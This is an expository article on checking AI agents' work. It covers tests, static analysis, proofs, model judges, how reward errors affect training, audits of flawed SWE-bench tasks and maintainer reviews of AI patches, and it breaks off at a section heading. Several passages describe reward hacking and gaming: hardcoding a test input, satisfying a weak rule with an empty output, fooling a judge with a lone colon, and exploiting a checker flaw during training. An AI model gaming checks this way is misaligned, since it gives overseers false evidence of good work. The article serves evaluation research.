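# Deterministic metrics and model judges for verifying open-ended AI work

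## What checking an agent's work means

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell, a code editor or a browser, and produces a result such as a change to a program, a report or a completed web form. Checking that result means deciding whether it does what the person who asked for it wanted. People used to do this by reading the work and trying it out, but they can no longer do so for much of what agents produce. Lahiri (2026) observes in *Intent Formalization* that AI systems write code faster than anyone can review it, and that the code tends to look right, compile and pass a few tests even when it is subtly wrong. So other programs check the work, or other language models read and grade it.

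A small task is enough to show the difficulties. Suppose a company rents out rooms by the hour, and some customers have ended up with overlapping bookings for the same room. The company asks an agent to write a function that merges each customer's overlapping bookings, and then to email the customers about the changes. The agent's function sorts the bookings by starting time and goes down the list, joining any booking that starts before the previous one has ended. Here is the joining step, first as the agent wrote it and then as it ought to be:

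```
merged_end = later.end                      # what the agent wrote
merged_end = max(earlier.end, later.end)    # what the task needs
```

Merging a 1–3 booking with a 2–5 booking correctly gives 1–5. But merging 1–5 with 2–3 gives 1–3, which drops two hours the customer had reserved. The confirmation email is courteous and well written, but it gives the customer the wrong time.

### Five kinds of check

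An example test runs the function on an input chosen in advance and compares the output with an expected answer. Most people would choose a staggered pair like 1–3 and 2–5, which the faulty function handles correctly. Only a nested pair exposes the bug. A test can also route the emails to a dummy mail server, count them and search them for the right times, but a text search can't determine whether a customer would understand the message.

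A static analyser examines source code without running it and looks for things that are wrong in almost any program, such as a number where the code needs text, a variable that never receives a value, or a call to the mail function with an argument missing. The agent's faulty line puts a valid time into a variable meant for times, so an off-the-shelf analyser doesn't flag it.

In a property-based test, a program generates many random inputs and checks every output against a general rule, such as "an hour is booked after the merge exactly when it was booked before". If the program picks the four end points of two bookings at random, a third of the pairs are nested, so ten pairs have about a 98% chance of exposing the bug. For the emails, somebody could write a rule like "one message per changed booking", but few others.

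A formal proof shows that the same sort of rule, written in logic, holds for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The agent's function has no such proof, because 1–5 and 2–3 break the rule. A proof could also show that the code calls the mail service once for each changed booking, but not that the emails are well worded.

The last kind of check is a model judge, a language model that is given the request, the code and the emails, often with a rubric (a list of written criteria), and returns a grade. It is the only check that can assess whether the emails are clear and suitably apologetic. Like a careful human reader, it may also notice the missing `max`, but it isn't guaranteed to.

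The booking task therefore mixes two kinds of work that Raschka, in *exact match vs llm as a judge*, distinguishes by the form of the answer. Raschka checks correctness directly when it has one standard form or an executable check, and adds a judge with a rubric when good answers differ in content and wording, keeping some human review to calibrate the judge. For mixed work, Raschka advises running both and keeping the scores separate, because a single overall score makes failures hard to diagnose.

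All five checks depend on somebody having worked out what "right" means, and the request leaves gaps. For example, the company never said whether bookings that only touch, such as 1–3 and 3–5, should merge. Either reading is reasonable, but a test that expects 1–5 will fail a function that keeps them separate. Lahiri distinguishes the specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which establishes that the code does it, and argues that the specification is scarcer.

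Even a specification that looks thorough can be too weak. For example, the faulty result 1–3 and an empty calendar both satisfy the rule "no two bookings in the output overlap, and every booked hour in the output was booked in the input". Lahiri describes the same weakness in a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated test then showed that a function returning an empty list would always satisfy it.

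### Repeatable verdicts and Rice's theorem

Tests, static analysers and proof checkers are usually deterministic, as are property-based tests with a fixed random seed. A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same output in the same environment. This is useful because anyone can rerun the check and see why it passed or failed, but the verdict can still be wrong. For example, the test with 1–3 and 2–5 will pass the faulty booking function every time.

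Real checkers have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, cites an audit of widely used programs for marking mathematical answers. The auditors rewrote reference answers into mathematically identical forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and ran them through four configurations of the software. These programs give the same verdict on the same answer every time, but the strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerated a small relative error.

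Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no checker can be right about every program's behavior. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has such a property.

No program can infallibly recognise which programs merge bookings correctly. Suppose a checker could. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A to the end, discards its result, and then merges the bookings correctly. The new program does its job exactly when A finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every program.

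Programs can still be checked automatically, with some concessions. *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview by Cousot, who helped found the theory of sound approximation, lists the options for an automatic tool: it may run forever on some programs, miss some errors, or raise some false alarms. Course notes from the University of Oregon describe a choice of two out of three properties: automatic, terminating and exact. Giving up a little exactness can make very little difference in practice. Cousot notes that industry has used analysers with few or no false alarms for particular families of properties. Møller and Schwartzbach point out in *Static Program Analysis* that a suitable approximation can cover every possible execution of a program, whereas testing can reveal errors but never show that there are none.

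Such tools could catch the booking bug if someone stated the property to check. Cousot describes octagonal analysis, which tracks inequalities between pairs of variables, and "the merged booking ends no earlier than the first one did" is such an inequality.

The theorem also doesn't rule out proving one particular function correct. With `max` in place, the booking function has a short proof. The theorem doesn't cover bounded questions either. If bookings start and end on whole hours within one day, there are 300 possible bookings and so 90,000 ordered pairs, and a program can run the function on every pair, with a time limit for each. The theorem doesn't apply to the emails, because they are not programs.

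*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's language model team, Qwen, cites Rice's theorem as independent support for its view that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. The theorem adds less support than it seems to, because the paper's main argument is that people never fully write down what they want, and that would be true even if every property of every program were decidable.

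### Validity, coverage and gameability

Since no check is right about everything, the useful thing is to know how it goes wrong. The validity of a check is how well its verdicts match whether the work does what the person wanted. A check can err in two directions. Its false-accept rate, *a*, is the share of bad work that it passes, and its false-reject rate, *r*, is the share of good work that it fails. (The more common term, "false positive", is treacherous here. In Cousot's field it means a false alarm about a sound program; in research on training language models it means a wrong answer that the checker accepts.)

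What a user of the check mostly wants to know is something else again: of the work that passed, how much is good? That depends on *a* and *r*, but also on *g*, the share of good work among everything the agent submits:

$$\text{share of accepted work that is good} = \frac{g(1-r)}{g(1-r) + (1-g)a}$$

The share of accepted work that is good equals the good work that passes divided by all the work that passes. If half of 1,000 submissions are good (*g* = 0.5), and the check rejects 5% of the good ones (*r* = 0.05) and accepts 20% of the bad ones (*a* = 0.2), then 475 good submissions and 100 bad ones pass. About 83% of the accepted submissions are therefore good.

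If the same check is used on a weaker agent, or on the same agent with harder tasks, only one submission in ten might be good. The check then passes 95 good submissions and 180 bad ones, so the share of passed submissions that are good drops to about 35%, even though the check has not changed. An accuracy figure for a check therefore does not carry over from one agent to another, or from easy tasks to hard ones.

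Measuring *a* and *r* requires comparing the verdicts with a reference standard, usually human review. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Lahiri reports a small controlled study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code. They were correct 40% of the time unaided and 84% of the time with a tool that first asked them to approve or reject a few example tests.

Studies that compare a judge with people often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is the observed agreement rate minus the rate expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance rate. If a judge and a person each pass 90% of the work at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0 and 91% agreement gives only 0.5.

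Coverage is the share of what the person wanted that the check can assess. A proof that the merging function is correct may have no errors on merging and still cover none of the wording of the emails. High validity on the covered part does not show that the rest of the work is good. There is some evidence that faults tend to occur together. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, collected short Python programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests but failed a much larger hidden set. Neither set tested for naming, commenting or length conventions, but these programs also broke those conventions more often than the correct programs did.

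Gameability is how far an agent optimising for the check's score can raise it without improving the work. An agent that can see the booking test could pass it by adding a line that returns 1–5 whenever the input is exactly 1–3 and 2–5. It could satisfy the weak rule about overlaps by returning an empty calendar. Model judges can also be gamed. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. The Qwen team sorts checks by similar criteria, scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and so also considers cost.

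Gameability and low validity are separate problems, and a check can have one without the other. A judge that accepts a lone colon as a correct answer could still grade thousands of ordinary answers with hardly an error, because few honest agents submit a colon. Its false-accept rate on those answers would not reveal the weakness.

### What repeated attempts do to a check

Nobody has to cheat for optimisation to change the picture. Suppose a check accepts bad work only 5% of the time, and an agent that cannot do the task at all keeps submitting until something passes. If each bad attempt has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one of 50 gets through is

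$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Agents write something, run the tests, revise and run them again, so a check has many chances to accept bad work. A check that correctly rejects 95% of bad attempts has a 92% chance of accepting at least one out of about 50, if its errors are independent.

The odds are better for an agent that sometimes succeeds, but only up to a limit. Stroebl and colleagues studied resampling, in which a model generates solutions until one passes. On any single task, the formula above gives the probability that the first accepted solution is good. That probability is the same whether the model took one attempt or a thousand, so more computing does not raise it.

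When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, though, more attempts lower the share of accepted work that is good. For example, *r* is still 0.05 and *a* is still 0.2, but half the tasks are now easy (90% of attempts are good) and half are very hard (1% are good). After one attempt per task, about 80% of the accepted work is good. If the agent keeps trying until every task has an accepted solution, that share falls to about 51%, because nearly all the easy tasks were accepted in the first round and almost everything accepted later comes from the hard ones.

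Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They took at least 200 solutions per task from several models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. They checked the solutions with the benchmark's original tests and treated a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. Weaker models produced false accepts at higher rates. For some of them, even unlimited attempts filtered by the original tests would not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time. When the researchers subtracted four points for accepting a wrong solution and added one for accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computing.

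Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from this ceiling because a proof checker never accepts a false proof, but the exemption covers only the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi note that the core of Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, even if that statement is badly written. Tests are less reliable than proof checkers. They treat a program as a black box, so they can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), another study of repeated sampling, illustrates this with two software examples.

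The weak part of the 92% calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. A deterministic check gives the same verdict on the same output, so submitting identical code 50 times gains nothing, and attempts that share a mistake get the same verdict on it. If the test suite lacks a nested pair, every version of the booking function with the wrong line passes on the first try, whereas none passes if the suite includes one.

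Gupta and Joshi cite a result showing that real attempts can be far from independent. An automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in real software projects. One attempt succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts raised the total to only 28.5%. If every task had offered the same independent 18.4% chance on each attempt, the total would have reached 33% after two. The attacker easily found a flaw in some test suites but never found one in others.

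### Training against a check

Training puts much more pressure on a check than 50 attempts do. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, named the usual method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model writes an answer to a prompt, a program checks it, and the answer receives a fixed reward if it is correct (10 in *Tulu 3*) and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Many laboratories now use a variant called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. As this repeats over thousands of prompts, the kinds of answers the check accepts become more common, including wrong answers that it accepts by mistake.

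At first, developers largely trusted programmatic rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used no learned reward models because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the trained model gets high scores in ways that do not serve the task.

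Gupta and Joshi think the preference for rule-based checks was sound but the confidence in them was too high. In one study they cite, models had to work out a general logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were correct. Models trained with this checker learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

How much error can training stand? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a neat answer for errors that strike at random. What counts is the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, which in the notation above is

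$$J = (1 - r) - a.$$

When *J* is positive, training improves the model, and noise mainly slows the improvement. When *J* is zero, the reward carries no information and the model drifts. When *J* is negative, bad answers earn rewards more often than good ones, and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues derived this from a simplified model of GRPO. They then trained a small language model to write Python while flipping some of its rewards at random, and saw training change from helping to hurting when *J* crossed zero. The check in the worked example has a *J* of 0.75, well above zero.

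Random errors are less harmful, however. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, because a model can learn to trigger some errors and not others. In controlled arithmetic tasks, experimenters made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a planted flaw that worked only half the time. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

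A missing nested pair in the booking tests differs from the "python" flaw because the wrong line and the right line earn the same reward, so training favors neither. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of leaky tests on short Python problems that found something similar. The holes in the tests added about 8 points to the reward during training and changed accuracy on fresh problems by 0.2. The model got no worse, but the reward made it look better than it was.

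## Hidden tests: the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The best-known scores for coding agents come from tests that the agent never sees. Open-source developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, and benchmark makers collected them later.

### How a merged fix becomes a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a collection of tasks built from issues and pull requests in 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In an issue, someone reports a bug or requests a feature. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that usually contains new code and new tests, and the maintainers merge it once they approve. For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). It does not see the tests or the developers' own fix, which benchmark makers call the gold patch.

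Two groups of tests grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the agent's patch broke something that used to work. A patch solves the task only if it passes every test in both groups, so a single unfair test is enough to fail it.

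Suppose the booking function were such a task. The issue reports that merging 1–5 with 2–3 loses two hours. A fail-to-pass test checks that this pair gives 1–5, and a pass-to-pass test checks that 1–3 and 2–5 still give 1–5. An agent that adds the missing `max` passes both. But if the original developer's fix also moved the joining step into a new function called `join_pair`, and the new test calls that function directly, the agent's equally good repair fails because the issue never mentioned the name.

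OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers examined each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 without major problems became SWE-bench Verified. The data company Scale AI later built a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025). It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and some of the problems would take a professional days. People checked every task and added context to the descriptions. For the 731 public tasks, the agent also receives lists of requirements and of interfaces it must provide, so it should have less to guess.

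### The tasks that o3 kept failing

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

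The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to make a diagram tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints. The developer's solution happened to include a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, so they crash on any patch without a function of that name before checking any diagrams. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior the task description didn't mention. One task, from the mathematics library sympy, is based on a pull request that fixed three issues, but the agent sees only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had assorted other problems.

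The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, which is still enough to explain the plateau. An agent that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score 83.6%, so an agent scoring 80.9% had little room to improve legitimately.

The choice of tasks also meant that the audit revealed a good deal about false rejects but very little about false accepts. If a test suite accepts faulty patches, o3 will tend to pass it, and the sample excluded tasks that o3 passed.

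OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact wording of some tasks, evidently because those tasks were in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### Four faults in SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted five months. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI audited those tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter compared the instructions for all 731 tasks with the tests and with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed.

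In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and read nearby code. This helped them distinguish real gaps in the task description from details that a careful programmer would infer from the project's conventions. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.

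In the other, five engineers assessed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the automatic analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts could be too low. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, but this agreement is less impressive because the engineers eventually saw the automatic analysis. Outsiders can't examine the other 26% because OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

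OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests require an unstated implementation detail, like `get_annotation`. Underspecified prompts omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer, as in the sympy task. Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the agent in the wrong direction. In one Pro task, for example, the function takes an `Element` (one part of a web page) according to the description, but the test passes it a whole `Document`. These three faults cause false rejects, because an agent can follow the description exactly and still fail.

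The fourth type, low-coverage tests, causes false accepts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task asks for a new cache, which keeps data at hand for quick reuse, but the tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache can pass them all even if its write function does nothing and its read function never finds anything.

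This sorting uses the description as the standard of good work, because an agent that receives only the description can't be expected to meet requirements known only to the developers. Someone who judges by the original developers' intentions could call the one-issue sympy patch incomplete and its failure correct, but that failure would still be weak evidence about the agent's ability to program.

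Agents can pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model scores 80.3%, at least 10 points of its score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since an agent can happen to choose the name that a strict test requires. Others may come from weak tests or from memory of the project's code, and the score alone doesn't show which passes are deserved.

### The errors that leave no trace

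Agents and engineers differed most over low-coverage tests. Engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while agents chose it in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative and missed some overlapping problems.

False accepts are also easier to overlook, because a pass gives no one a reason to look closer, whereas a plausible patch that fails a test does. Once someone suspects a false accept, however, it is much easier to prove than a false reject. It takes only one new test that the gold patch passes and the agent's patch fails, provided the task requires the behavior being tested. There is no comparably simple proof of a false reject, because the failing patch might just be wrong.

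*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write such tests. One agent splits the task description into separate requirements and writes a test for each one the patch may violate. It keeps only the tests that the gold patch passes. A second agent then discards any test that checks for something the description doesn't require. Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, 34.4% failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting those runs as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

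The gold patch protects this method against tests with wrong answers, but a model still decides what the description requires. The drop to 33.2% also corrects only one kind of error, since good patches that the original tests rejected still count as failures. *TESTJACK*'s figure is compatible with the engineers' 9.4% because it counts runs, while theirs counts tasks by their main fault, and a test suite with a single gap may accept many patches that share a mistake.

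*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a similar figure for Verified alone, where new tests showed that 26.8% of passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch. That figure probably overstates the rate of false accepts, because two correct patches can behave differently where the issue leaves a choice open. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently from the gold patch. None of these figures measures whether a maintainer would want the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated that by asking maintainers.

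### Names the description never gives

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) measured how much unstated names hurt agents' results on SWE-Milestone, another benchmark that grades agents with a project's own tests. Ding uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for cases where passing the tests requires information that the description doesn't state, such as the name of a constant, the path of a file or the exact wording of a message. ("Oracle" is the testing field's word for whatever decides the right answer.)

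Ding built a static analyser that lists and classifies every name, path and fixed value a test depends on. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real gaps. Of the benchmark's 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path the agent was never told and couldn't infer.

The comparison used build units, which are parts of a project that compile together. Units with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. The affected units could also have been harder in other ways, so Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, which was known to be correct. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled. So a missing name is enough to make a correct solution fail, although this doesn't prove that names account for the whole 32-point difference.

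The problem is avoidable. In four other benchmarks, Ding found gaps in at least a third of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to match the tests.

### Wrong scores in the right order

When Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone, scores within individual projects moved but the order of the leaderboard held. There is a simple reason why this can happen. With *g* again the share of an agent's work that is good, and *r* and *a* the tests' two error rates, the agent's expected score is

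$$s = g(1-r) + (1-g)a.$$

If two agents face the same *r* and *a*, the difference between their scores is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (g_1 - g_2)(1 - r - a).$$

The last factor is *J*, the quantity that determines whether training on noisy rewards helps or hurts. As long as *J* is positive, the better agent gets the higher expected score, and the faults only shrink its lead. Suppose two agents do good work on 80% and 70% of tasks, with *r* at 0.15 and *a* at 0.10. Their expected scores are 70% and 62.5%, which are both too low but still rank the agents correctly.

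The argument fails if the tests reject good patches from the two agents at different rates. An agent that remembers the project's code will tend to choose the names the tests use, so fewer of its good patches fail. If *r* drops to 0.02 for the weaker agent, it scores 71.6% and overtakes the stronger one. Ding found that the affected tests favor agents that reproduce the original names. OpenAI saw something similar when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task needed an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't require. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

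Other evidence suggests that rankings near the top are fragile. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites a project that added tougher tests to Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the old ones had accepted, and the top 30 submissions all changed rank. But *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the benchmark can't statistically separate its top entries anyway, and small changes can reorder entries with such close scores.

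Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests that seemed too strict and regraded the patches that had failed. This would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, raising their scores by 6.6 to 12 points. The increases differ by at most 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, so an agent with a lead larger than that would keep it. A leaderboard with faulty tests can therefore still separate a strong agent from a much weaker one, but it is unreliable for ranking two agents with similar scores and even less reliable for estimating what share of real bugs an agent can fix.

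### Model judges as auditors of tests

The tests in these benchmarks are deterministic checks, and model judges working with people found many of their faults. Running a test shows whether a patch passes, but not whether the test is fair, which depends on what the description means. Ding's analyser shows that a fixed procedure can do part of this work, since a program can check whether a name appears in a text, but deciding whether a competent reader would have inferred some behavior takes judgment.

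Aggarwal and Hu asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a task's tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the description but not the tests. Each model saw only the description and the tests. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4, and a task counted as too strict only if both gave it at least a 3. On tasks with known answers that were not used to develop the prompt, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol alone.

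Those were fairly clear cases, however. Three human annotators had approved every sound task, and at least 90% of the top submissions had solved it. When the same two judges reviewed the full benchmarks, their kappa fell from 0.82 to about 0.61, so the error rates are probably higher on ordinary tasks. The judges flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks and 23% of Verified, which human reviewers had already screened for this fault.

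To check the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed. Some would have passed after any loosening. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, but it doesn't show that all the patches that now passed are correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges.

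Scale AI and Reflection AI went further and repaired the benchmark. Dan and colleagues audited it with models in two ways. One agent compared each task's description with its tests and gold patch. Separately, four agent configurations attempted every task, and a model judge checked the failures for patches that followed a reasonable reading of the description. The second method flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed. In one of them, a security scanner has to report the name of an application. Agents that followed the instructions reported `Sample.app`, but the test accepted only `Sample`. No configuration had solved the task before the repair, but once the description mentioned removing the suffix, all five systems tested solved it.

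Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flags that models raised in these two audits, and found no fault in 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. More than half of those 45 had been wrongly flagged for descriptions that gave away the solution. When an engineer rewrote a description, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a solution from the new text. The rewrite went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This checks for false rejects more directly than another opinion would, but it shows only that one fresh reader's solution passes, and another correct solution might still fail.

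The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures count different things. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading setup or to a stated fact about the environment. Some of those faults had nothing to do with the wording of a test. For example, when an agent correctly updated a sample settings file that the hidden tests also needed to change, the old grader could not install its tests and marked the patch as a failure.

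On the 642 tasks that remain, the best of the 11 systems tested solves 99.4% and the weakest solves 87.2%. The rise in scores since July reflects newer models as well as fairer tests, so it doesn't measure how much the faults had lowered scores. The repair also did less about weak tests than about unfair ones. The engineers removed 33 tasks with weak tests but didn't add tests to any of the weak suites they found.

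## Patches that pass the tests, read by maintainers and by models

Before merging a change, maintainers read it to check that it works, follows the project's conventions, leaves unrelated code alone and will be easy to modify later. Hidden tests only partly check whether it works and hardly check the rest, so even a perfectly fair test suite could pass patches that no maintainer would merge.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an early pilot which suggested that this happens often. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the human developers had written. METR staff then read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge. Of the four that passed, one got the core of the task wrong, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own.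 The staff estimated that it would take 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average.

Four passing patches is a very small sample, though, and the readers were not maintainers of the projects. No one knew either how many human-written patches the same readers would have rejected.

### What the maintainers saw

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that dealt with these weaknesses. Four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones, all for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

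The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects from before each fix. They knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They ignored missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones, which was generous to the agents given what the pilot had found.

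In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only AI patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check whether the failing patches deserved rejection, maintainers also read 31 of them, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where valid work had failed the tests. But those patches were not a random sample, and 27 tasks are too few to establish how often valid work fails.

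### Human patches on their second review

The projects had merged all 47 human patches years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time.

So a maintainer's verdict is a noisy reference standard. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and METR concludes that some of the rejections reflect personal judgment about the last details. Some may also have occurred because projects tighten their standards over the years, or because these reviewers lacked the automated style checks and test runs that normally accompany a review.

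To allow for the noise, METR divides a model's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, then

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50,$$

which means that they accept the model's work half as often as they accept human work. The test scores need no such adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

The division corrects for reviewers rejecting good patches, but not for reviewers accepting bad ones. If maintainers wrongly accept 10% of bad patches, a 34% acceptance rate means that only (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, of the model's patches are as good as the human ones. The 68% is also uncertain, because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 54% to 80%, and dividing 34% by those bounds gives an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The study's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

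### A gap of 24 points

After the adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or roughly a third after the adjustment. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were 54%, the gap would still be about 15 points, so noise in the baseline can't account for all of it.

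Maintainers' fussiness about small details doesn't explain the gap either. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The gap varied widely between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether their larger gaps come from stricter project standards or stricter reviewers.

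Some rejections were for bugs the tests missed, where the patch did not fix the issue or broke something else. Others were for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor but also had more passing patches that failed at the core of the task. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. More tests could catch the bugs, but tests of a program's behavior cannot detect that its code is hard to read.

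METR treats the evidence that the gap is growing as weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, and in scikit-learn it is reversed.

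The study also gave each agent a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get the reviewer's comments and revise. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of mergeable work, and better instructions might remove many of the complaints. A maintainer may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the project. The study included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

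### A rubric written inside the repository

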